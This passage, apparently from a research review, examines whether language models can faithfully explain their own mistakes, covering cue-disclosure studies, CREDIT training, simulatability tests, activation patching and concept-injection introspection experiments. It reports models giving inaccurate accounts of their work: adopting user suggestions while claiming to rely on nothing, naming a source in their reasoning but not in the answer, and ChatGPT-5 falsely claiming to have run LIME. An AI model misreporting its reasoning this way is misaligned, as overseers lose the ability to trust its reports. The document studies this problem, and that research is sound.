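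Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design for language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues used it on reasoning models. Both groups found that models often followed a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning. An explanation can also attribute an answer to a cue that made no difference, so a test that counts only omissions would give a perfect score to a model that attributed its answers to every cue in the input.

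### Eleven models and a user's guess

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error. In October 2026 they gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions, about half trivia and half questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one, worded "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They asked the model to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

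To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it and counted how often the model gave the suggested answer anyway. They then sorted the cases as follows:

- The suggestion was influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four runs without it.
- It was not influential if the model gave some other answer, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it.
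- If the model adopted the suggestion and the four runs split two and two, they left the case unscored. This happened in no more than about 6% of cases.

This is the counterfactual criterion with thresholds added to account for chance. It covers only changes in the answer, so a suggestion doesn't count as influential if it made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. Nor does a suggestion that pushed the model towards a third answer. Another language model judged whether two answers matched and whether the final line attributed the answer to the suggestion. Two human annotators agreed with it on 89% to 99% of the items they checked.

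The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

All eleven models had a balanced accuracy between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.66. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 named more than half, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named the most, but its final line was almost useless to a reader because it named the suggestion nearly as often when the suggestion had no effect. In a sample of the full replies, the researchers found an admission outside the final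 line in at most 3% of the influential cases.

Whether a model named a cue also depended heavily on how the cue was presented, so a model's record with one kind of cue is poor evidence of how it will do with another. In a smaller test, the researchers put the suggested answer in the system message, labelled as an answer key for grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer, and never in the others. It had named only 8% of influential user suggestions. When the researchers replaced the key with a neutral note stating the answer, Gemini credited the note almost every time, whether or not it had needed the note. GPT-5 never named the answer key, but the key changed its answer only eight times.

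### Which of these answers were mistakes?

Many of the influenced answers in this study were correct, because a right suggestion can correct an answer that would have been wrong. Zhou and colleagues give a full breakdown for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 462 trivia questions that it consistently got either right or wrong without help. Suggestions changed its answer 188 times, with 93 corrections and 95 mistakes in which the model adopted a wrong suggestion.

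The suggestion caused only 37 of those 95 errors. In those 37, the model usually answered correctly without the user's false suggestion, so removing it would have removed the error. In the other 58, the model usually got the question wrong by itself, and the suggestion only replaced one wrong answer with another.

For the leading models, the paper separates right suggestions from wrong ones, which lead to mistakes when a model adopts them. The nine models that disclosed least named the suggestion in only 30% of the mistakes it led to, compared with 13% of the correct answers it led to.

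The results change again when the comparison includes mistakes that the model would have made without the user's suggestion. In both columns below, the model gave the wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Blamed the suggestion when it was influential | Blamed it when the model would have given that answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nine other leading models, pooled | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 54% |
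| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 79% |

On these mistakes, balanced accuracy is about 0.58 for both the nine models and GPT-5.5, and 0.52 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.5 loses its lead because it blames the user's suggestion for more than half of the mistakes it would have made anyway. The second column is based on fewer cases than the first because models rarely arrive at exactly the suggested wrong answer on their own.

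Because of that rarity, an outsider can use a simple rule to diagnose the mistake, attributing a wrong answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule on three open-weight models, using all the questions with a wrong suggestion, including those where the model ignored it. Its balanced accuracy was 0.94 to 0.99. A user who knows that an answer is wrong and remembers suggesting it can therefore work out the cause without asking the model. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, even an accurate admission from the model is then weak evidence of self-knowledge, because an observer could have given the same explanation. When the suggestion was right, the rule's accuracy was close to chance for two of the three models, since those models could often answer correctly without it.

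### Training a model on what it would have said

Zhou and colleagues then tried to train the missing ability with a method called CREDIT, one of several attempts to improve models' self-reports. They give a model a question with a cue, then run it four more times without the cue to determine whether the cue influenced its answer. A program rewrites only the last line of the model's original reply. If the cue was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line reads "none". They then train the model on thousands of its own replies edited this way. The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so no person has to write them.

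The researchers trained four small open-weight models on four kinds of cue: users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On 105 new questions with user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B, and from about 0.6 to at least 0.85 for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On the 1,708 questions that the leading models had answered, the trained Qwen models scored 0.79 and 0.81, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.5.

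Training Qwen3-8B on the same replies with the labels shuffled left its balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning to write the final line was not enough to produce the gain. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer gave 0.51, and a stricter wording gave 0.56. The most informative control was training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its chain of thought instead of in the final line. Balanced accuracy then reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line. The model could write in its reasoning that the suggestion was shaping its answer and then tell the user that it had relied on nothing. A model that omits a cause from its answer may therefore still have had information about it.

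Training changed what Qwen3-8B reported but barely changed how often wrong suggestions misled it. They turned its right answers into wrong ones 19% of the time before training and 18% afterwards.

A harder test uses only answers that agree with the user's suggestion, so the model can't simply check whether the two match. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on this test from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned something about when it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. It could have learned this without introspection. The researchers built a classifier that used only the question and the suggested answer, and it predicted fairly well whether the suggestion had influenced the model, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the trained model's statement raised this to 0.87. When the classifier's input also included whether the suggestion was correct,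 it scored 0.91 without the statement, and adding the statement raised that by only 0.03. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the model's reports are accurate, but not that they come from introspection.

After training, Qwen3-8B was still wrong about the cue in 339 of 2,121 replies, or roughly one in six. Annotators examined 100 of these errors, including 50 false attributions. In 48 of those 50, the model had credited information it didn't need. For example, when a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses, the model attributed the answer to its own knowledge of the game in its reasoning, and it also answered 32 in all four runs without the suggestion. But in its final line, it wrote that it would not have given this answer without the user's suggestion.

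But in most of the omissions, 32 of 50, the model adopted an outside answer and presented it as its own knowledge. Of those 32 answers, 18 were wrong. Without a suggestion, the model always answered "Bobby Ewing" when asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it agreed and wrote that it had relied on nothing. In another case, a tag marked "verified answer" led it to say that Ramón Mercader had assassinated Fidel Castro. Its reasoning correctly identified the tag as the source, but its final line read "none". Both kinds of error were more common when the model's unaided answers varied from run to run, which is also when a user would have most reason to ask what influenced the answer.

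The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of cue. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for tags attached to the question, which were not in the training data, but barely changed for notes in the system message (0.62 to 0.63). A version of the model trained only on user suggestions got worse at recognising the influence of tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to answer either "your suggestion" or "none", and in an earlier trial it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 tool outputs that had changed its answer. Training a model to report one cause may therefore make it worse at reporting others.

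Rerunning the model without the suspect part of its input is still more accurate than asking the model what misled it. One extra run without the suggestion reproduces the four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly inflated because that run is one of the four. More runs are needed as the number of suspect parts grows, and some parts can't be removed cleanly. For instance, deleting a tool's output from the middle of an agent's work changes the agent's task.

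### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, reaches a more favourable result with the prediction test outlined earlier. It covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most inputs are short profiles from real data sets, describing, for example, a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may soon resign. A model judges one profile, explains its judgment, and then judges a second profile that differs in at most two features. Five other language models predict the second judgment, first without the explanation and then with it.

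If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, the paper's measure is

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes. A score of 1 means observers predict every answer correctly with the explanation, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it makes their predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Scores across the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

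To test whether any sensible explanation would help observers just as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped observers more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined, while Claude's emphasized that her salary was low for her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show more years at the company and a higher degree, only GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five observers correctly predicted each model's new answer when they saw its own explanation, and got it wrong when they saw the other model's.

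This is evidence that an explanation can contain information about the particular model that wrote it, and the paper interprets it as privileged access. The effect is small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of observers' errors, while explanations borrowed from other capable models that had reached the same answer removed 31.7%. In every family, borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% as much benefit as the models' own. Stronger observers gained less, about five percentage points of accuracy compared with eleven or twelve for weaker ones, because they predicted better to begin with.

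For the leading models in the study, about 6% to 9% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. This may overstate how often explanations mislead, because some observers would have predicted wrongly without them. In one case, a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead, killing four men in the car instead of four women on the crossing. It justified this as avoiding a deliberate swerve into pedestrians, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 and cited her job as an executive. It reversed the prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, though it's unclear which of the two made the difference because both changed between the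 profiles.

These tests covered right and wrong judgments together. GPT-5.2 was right about two-thirds of the time on the six data sets with known answers, so about a third of its explanations for those sets were about mistakes. The paper doesn't report the gain for the mistakes separately.

### How both results can hold

One of the two studies varied details such as a patient's age or an employee's salary, which anyone would expect to affect the judgment, and its prompt asked the model to discuss how such details had influenced it. The other varied a user's hesitant guess at a trivia answer, which shouldn't matter to a model that knows the answer. People showed the same contrast when they explained their choices of homes and stockings.

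The same explanation can therefore pass the prediction test and fail the removal test. In the earlier chemistry example, the boiling-point explanation misleads anyone who wants to know how the model would answer without the colleague's note. But if the boiling point partly influences the model's answers, the explanation may still help an observer predict how the model would answer about a different compound. Explanations can improve predictions on average across many ordinary changes to the input, even if they never mention the cue that caused a particular error.

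*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that planted cues are becoming less useful for research because newer models increasingly resist them. Newer models do resist more often, but cues still change some of their answers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, suggestions changed the answer in 126 of 3,416 prompts (just under 4%) for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 396 (about 12%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 was the hardest to influence, but it named the suggestion in only 10% of the cases where the suggestion changed its answer. Someone diagnosing a failure is looking at one of those unusual cases, so the disclosure rate is more relevant to them than the average gain in prediction.

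### Are explanations worse when the answer is wrong?

One study does compare explanations of right and wrong answers. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two database records described the same thing. For example, a model might decide that two shops' listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 describe different products. The model then scored each field or word by how much it had contributed to that decision.

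To check the scores, the researchers removed the parts of each pair of records that were scored as most important, in stages from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. If the scores are faithful, removing the top few parts should cause most of the drop. The test gives a number, and lower is better. When the parts were whole fields, the models' own scores gave values of 0.15 to 0.32. Programs designed for the purpose, which alter the records many times and track the model's decisions, stayed below 0.1.

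For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the explanations were much less faithful when the decision was wrong. The gap in faithfulness between right and wrong decisions was 0.47 with a plain prompt and 0.48 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced it to 0.09. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was never more than 0.05. So explanations can be less faithful when someone needs a diagnosis, but the gap was large in only one of the three models and depended on the prompt.

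Teofili and colleagues suggest that models may be rationalising their answers, or that difficult records may produce both a wrong decision and a muddled explanation. The specialised programs did about equally well on right and wrong decisions, so the wrong decisions had causes in the input that an outside investigator could find. Claude's scores often missed those causes.

The researchers also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a standard method that queries a model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results, and it wrote out the equations. It could not have run the method, because it had produced everything in a single reply. In several conversations it admitted that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama described different procedures for different records, and some of them contradicted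 its own output. Claude said that it had used a rule of thumb based on comparing the fields and had not run a formal method, which is the most believable of the three accounts. However, Claude's scores deteriorated the most on wrong decisions, so a modest description of a method doesn't show that the method works.

### Explaining a mistake after hearing the right answer

Users often ask a model to diagnose a mistake only after telling it that it was wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested this situation in July 2026. Six models read three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to three writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. The experimenter then told each model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its choices.

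DeepSeek V4 did worst. In the version with no background information, it matched 23% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and reported an average confidence of 88%. It attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions. Its explanations were the most self-critical. Across three versions of the task, 68 of its 114 explanations contained some form of the word "stereotype", and 108 began by thanking the user. The paper concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgment, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model reached its answer.

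The first half of that conclusion is sound, but it doesn't support the second. A model that treats formal writing as a sign of age will often misjudge a formal teenager. If it then says that it relied on a stereotype, it may be right about the cause. DeepSeek's errors fit that account, since it assigned the most formal text to an adult nine times in ten. Its low accuracy isn't evidence against the admission either, because the model made every match before it learned the truth and no session had access to any other, so the admission couldn't have improved the results. The paper acknowledges this and suggests giving the model a new ordering of the texts after the reveal, in the same session. But that would test whether the model can use the diagnosis, not whether the diagnosis is true.

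GPT-4o misjudged the teenager's text almost as often as DeepSeek did, and it also usually chose the 28-year-old, yet only 2 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping. If the same stereotype misled both models, DeepSeek diagnosed the cause better. But DeepSeek may just apologise more readily, or GPT-4o may have described the same cause in other words. Counting one word can't distinguish these possibilities.

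To test whether the admission was correct, an experimenter would have to vary the writing style, for example by rewriting the teenager's answer casually with the same content, then run the match many times to see whether the models started choosing the 17-year-old. The study didn't vary the texts, but it did vary the instructions. One version reminded the models that people adapt their writing to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. If a model treats formality as a sign of age, this reminder should improve its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, which suggests that it had been relying on formality. DeepSeek's didn't improve, so either formality was not its main problem or the reminder was too weak to overcome it.

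In another version, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said that the answers came from a community-college biology final. With a neutral label ("a written survey"), it stayed at 94%. This comparison is the first half of a removal test, and it establishes that the college label led Claude to make mistakes. The second half would be to check whether Claude's explanations of those mistakes named the label, but the study counted only mentions of stereotyping, attempts to blame the text or the set-up, and thanks to the user.

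## Can a model report which internal computation went wrong?

Some errors can't be traced to misleading text in the prompt. When a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, nothing in the question suggests the wrong answer, so the cause has to lie in how the model processed it. Even when a hint does mislead a model, it does so through the model's activations, and another model may read the same hint and ignore it. Researchers look for these internal causes by changing the activations and observing how the answer changes. Some have also asked models whether they can detect such changes, which tests for privileged access more directly than comparing explanations does.

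### Editing a model while it runs

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer takes the numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones, called activations. Anyone who has the weights can record these activations during a run, and can also overwrite some of them before the next layer uses them.

Ablation is the simpler edit. The investigator runs the model on a question it gets wrong and records the probability of the wrong answer. They then rerun the question with the output of one part of the network, such as a group of neurons (the individual units in a layer), set to zero or to its average over many ordinary texts. If the wrong answer becomes much less likely, that part probably contributed to the error.

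Activation patching transplants activations from one run into another. In the earlier chemistry example, the model answers C whenever the prompt includes the colleague's note, and usually gives the right answer, A, when it doesn't. To find where in the network the note takes effect, an investigator would:

1. Replace the note with a harmless sentence of the same length, so that the positions in the two prompts line up, then run the model and save its activations.
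2. Put the note back, run the model again and record the probability of A.
3. Repeat that second run, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones.
4. Compare the new probability of A with the other two.

Suppose the probability of A is 0.80 with the harmless sentence, 0 with the note and 0.60 after the transplant. The transplant has then restored (0.60 − 0)/(0.80 − 0), or 75%, of the probability lost because of the note. Repeating this for every layer and position maps the route by which the note affects the answer. Transplanting activations from the misled run into the good one shows which are enough to produce the error.

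These edits can give wrong results, partly because networks often have backup pathways. When an investigator switches off one part, another can do its job and the answer stays the same. The investigator therefore has to edit the parts together as well as one at a time.

An edit can also push activations to values that never occur in normal use. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added patterns to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and found that strong additions caused what the paper calls "brain damage". A model with the pattern for "vegetables" added replied to an unrelated question that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and at higher strengths models often wrote garbled text. If an error disappears after an edit like that, the investigator may have broken the model without finding the cause. A milder version of this problem occurs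 when a model is nearly undecided between two answers, because almost any disturbance can then switch it to the right one. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons is a useful control.

### Bible verses and rupees

Capable models made a well-known mistake when they said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024 Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, traced this mistake in a Llama model. Its tool groups the neurons that were most active when the model answered and describes what each group usually responds to. Some of the groups responded to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. When Transluce suppressed groups like these, the model compared such numbers more accurately.

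In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and in a calendar 9/11 comes after 9/8. A model that processes 9.8 and 9.11 partly as verses or dates will therefore tend to treat 9.11 as larger.

A model asked to explain this mistake would most likely say that it had compared 8 with 11 as whole numbers, which is how a teacher would explain a pupil's error. That explanation is partly right. The verse pattern amounts to reading the digits after the point as a whole number, and someone using the explanation could correctly predict that the model also gets 9.7 and 9.12 wrong. But it leaves out what led the model to read the digits that way. Someone would need to know that to repair the model, or to predict that it would do better on 47.8 and 47.11, which look less like a familiar date.

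A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, reported using the tool on a different mistake. Asked about the "rs" in "berry", Llama had said there were none. The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, and "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model answered that there were two. A model asked to explain this mistake could easily repeat the usual explanation for letter-counting errors, that models read tokens and never see single letters. The reader's result suggests that the model instead took "rs" to mean rupees, but it doesn't establish this, because it comes from one question with no control. A simple check would be to reword the question to ask how often the letter r appears.

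### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own explanation. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum. A parallel pathway worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools and described widely in its training data.

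The model got this sum right, but it described its computation without consulting it, and the same habit could mislead someone after a mistake. Suppose it had answered 85. "I forgot to carry the 1" would fit that answer, since 6 + 9 leaves a 5 and 3 + 5 makes 8. But if the model adds by the two pathways, it doesn't carry, and the more likely cause is that its estimate of the size was about ten too low. A forgotten carry can only affect sums that need one, whereas a poor estimate could also turn 31 + 54 into 75. An investigator could therefore test the model's explanation without examining the network, by giving it a few hundred sums that need a carry and a few hundred that don't.

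In the same study, researchers examined why the model sometimes invents facts about people. By default, it declined to answer questions about names it didn't know, but a familiar name activated a "known entity" signal that turned off the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated this signal for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. False answers can arise naturally in the same way when a name is familiar enough to activate the signal but the model has no relevant facts about the person.

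A good self-diagnosis of such an error would be "I recognised the name and took that for knowing the answer." A model could say this even if it couldn't detect the misfire, because its training data include discussions of false familiarity in people. Lindsey points out that the mechanism for judging whether a name is known appears to run separately from the one that retrieves facts about the person, so the model can answer questions about its own knowledge without examining that knowledge. If so, a model asked "Did you really know that?" may just rely on the same faulty signal again.

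### Injected thoughts

These cases show models describing computations they didn't perform, but they don't show whether a model can ever introspect. Lindsey tested this with a method called concept injection, putting a known state into the model and then asking the model about it.

To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. If v is this difference, h is the model's activation at a chosen layer and α is a strength set by the experimenter, the injected activation is

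h′ = h + αv

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and that some trials would be controls, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept word. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

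Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the most effective layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials. In many of the failures, the model simply didn't detect the injection. In one case, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had affected its words without being detected.

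These rates apply when the model was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Asking a model about an ordinary error is closer to this second case.

### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to how models explain their past output. The experimenter asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, such as "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When the experimenter asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, models typically answered that it had been an accident.

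A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether it also used its earlier internal state, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting a random other word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. So the model's account of its output depended partly on its earlier internal state, which a reader of the transcript could not have seen.

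This is the best evidence here that a model can use privileged information about something it has already written. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, several models accepted and defended choices they hadn't made. But the model reported only whether a word matched what it was about to say, not why it was about to say it. When it had to give a reason, it confabulated.

The ability could still help with mistakes that occur when the random draw occasionally picks a word to which the model had given a low probability. By checking against its earlier state, the model might recognise such a slip and truthfully say that it had favoured a different answer. In most mistakes that people ask about, though, the model favoured the wrong answer all along. The result also suggests being cautious about tests that plant errors in a model's own turn, as Tsui's did, because some models may have internal evidence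 that they didn't write the planted sentence.

### What an outsider could have guessed

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) reject one common example, a model's description of how it wrote a piece of creative text, but accept some other reports as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue for a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its process for finding out about its internal state is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

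"Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI" tested this on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A model might read its own rambling paragraph and conclude that its temperature is high. That can count as introspection under a lightweight definition, because the conclusion may be correct and the temperature did cause the rambling. It doesn't count under a stricter definition, because another model could read the paragraph and reach the same conclusion with the same amount of computation. In the paper's experiments, models appeared to meet the lightweight definition but failed the stricter one.

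This standard is practical as well as philosophical. An overseer can use it to judge whether questioning the model that failed is worthwhile when a second model could read the transcript for the same price. It also adds cost to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) applied a similar comparison to experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In one design, researchers score many sentences using a model's activations and label each sentence high or low. They then show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Because the labels come from the model's own activations, correct answers look like self-knowledge.

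The sentences described actions, some of them unethical, and the labels partly matched whether the action was unethical, so the model could have learned to label the sentences by their meaning. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from an arbitrary internal direction with no such meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level a model would reach by always choosing the more common label. With another kind of label, simple classifiers given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models.

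They also re-examined an experiment more relevant to errors, which used prompts that contradict what a model knows, such as one presenting evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's internal state favoured each answer, sorted the measurements for each answer into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples.

| Model and belief measured | Model's own prediction | Classifier given only two names |
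|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3-70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier saw only names such as "France" and "Rome", not the prompt, so it had no sign that the prompt contained a falsehood. Singh and colleagues suggest that it learned a simple pattern, such as that models hold on more firmly to facts about places they have read about often. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the classifier could learn from hundreds of examples and the model from 30. It also doesn't prove that the model used the names in the same way. But a model that does no better than a guess from two names has given no evidence of introspection. Such an ability would be valuable, because a model that could tell when a false document was about to override its memory could warn the user before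 making the error.

### Noticing without knowing what

Concept injection avoids this objection because nothing in the text reveals whether an injection has happened. The dispute is instead about what the model detects. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among readable replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

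The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words that had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had been reading the injected content imperfectly, an injected "ocean" should have produced related guesses like "water" or "sea".

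Further experiments separated noticing from naming:

- When the experimenters planted the concept word in an earlier reply, correct naming rose more than detection did. At one layer of Qwen, it went from 6.1% to 23.8%.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less at the later layers.
- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, as though the continuing injection had to push the model off its first guess.

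Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is by other means. They still call this introspection, and compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people supply a plausible cause after the fact.

Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At a layer and injection strength where this didn't happen, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent replies. It reported an injection in itself more often than it gave any of these other answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think some true detection remains.

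Earlier checks had found no general tendency to say yes. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and yes answers did not increase. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* makes the same kind of comparison by measuring shifts in the probability of "yes". It argues that open-weight models react to a disturbance of their output without reading their own state.

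Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of control questions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injection shifted answers to obvious yes-or-no questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but shifted answers to confusing questions by up to 25.8 points. A disturbance is therefore more likely to change a model's answer when the model is unsure, as it would be about whether someone has injected a thought into its network. But when the prompt included a document favourable to introspection, answers to the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than answers to the confusing questions, so general disturbance doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

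Singh and colleagues added a "gaslighting" condition to Lindsey's experiment. Without changing the activations, they put a line in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the ordinary version of the test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the models were then given three options (an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, or neither), Llama did about as well as chance and chose injection most of the time, while Qwen mostly chose neither. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything irregular can explain the models' success in the original test.

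There are reasonable replies to this objection. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges that its experiments didn't compare injections with manipulated prompts, but points out that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations. A model that mistakes a manipulated prompt for an injection may therefore have noticed a real change and got the source wrong. Singh and colleagues agree that a true self-monitor could make that mistake. In another of Lindsey's tests, Claude models could name a word injected while they processed a sentence and still copy out the sentence, so they didn't simply confuse the injection with the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, uses ablation and patching to locate the parts of the network that produce the detection. Singh and colleagues cite it as a first step towards the evidence they want.

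They want that evidence because they require a model to represent its own thoughts, which behaviour alone can't establish. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and it would detect injections well without representing any thoughts. For diagnosing errors, this matters less than the confusion over sources. An overseer could make good use of a reliable threshold rule, but a report that doesn't show whether the cause was a strange prompt or a fault in the network is much less useful, because the two need different repairs.

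Shiller's post *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that much of what looks like introspection can be explained without it, which generally undermines the case for introspection. Outsiders can't edit the activations of the most promising models, so Shiller places the burden on researchers inside the companies that own them to show that those models are different, which seems fair. The results from open-weight models can't refute Lindsey's findings about Claude, but they show that a model can produce similar numbers for reasons other than introspection.

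### What an alarm would add to a diagnosis

If the most modest reading is correct and some models can weakly detect an unusual internal state, their warnings could still have some value. For example, if 50 of 1,000 errors involve an abnormal internal state and a model notices 20% of such states, it correctly flags 10 errors. If it never raises a false alarm, every alarm is worth investigating. But 100 control trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the model would also flag about 28 of the other 950 errors, and only about one alarm in four would be correct. In either case, the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence, lowering the chance of an abnormal state only from 5% to about 4%.

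When a model reports a disturbance, it also says what the disturbance was. A model that detects one and answers "apple" may be right that something was odd but wrong about what it was, and it states both in the same confident tone. Diagnosis requires the correct identification, so the investigator would do better to use only the model's answer about whether something was odd and discard its explanation.

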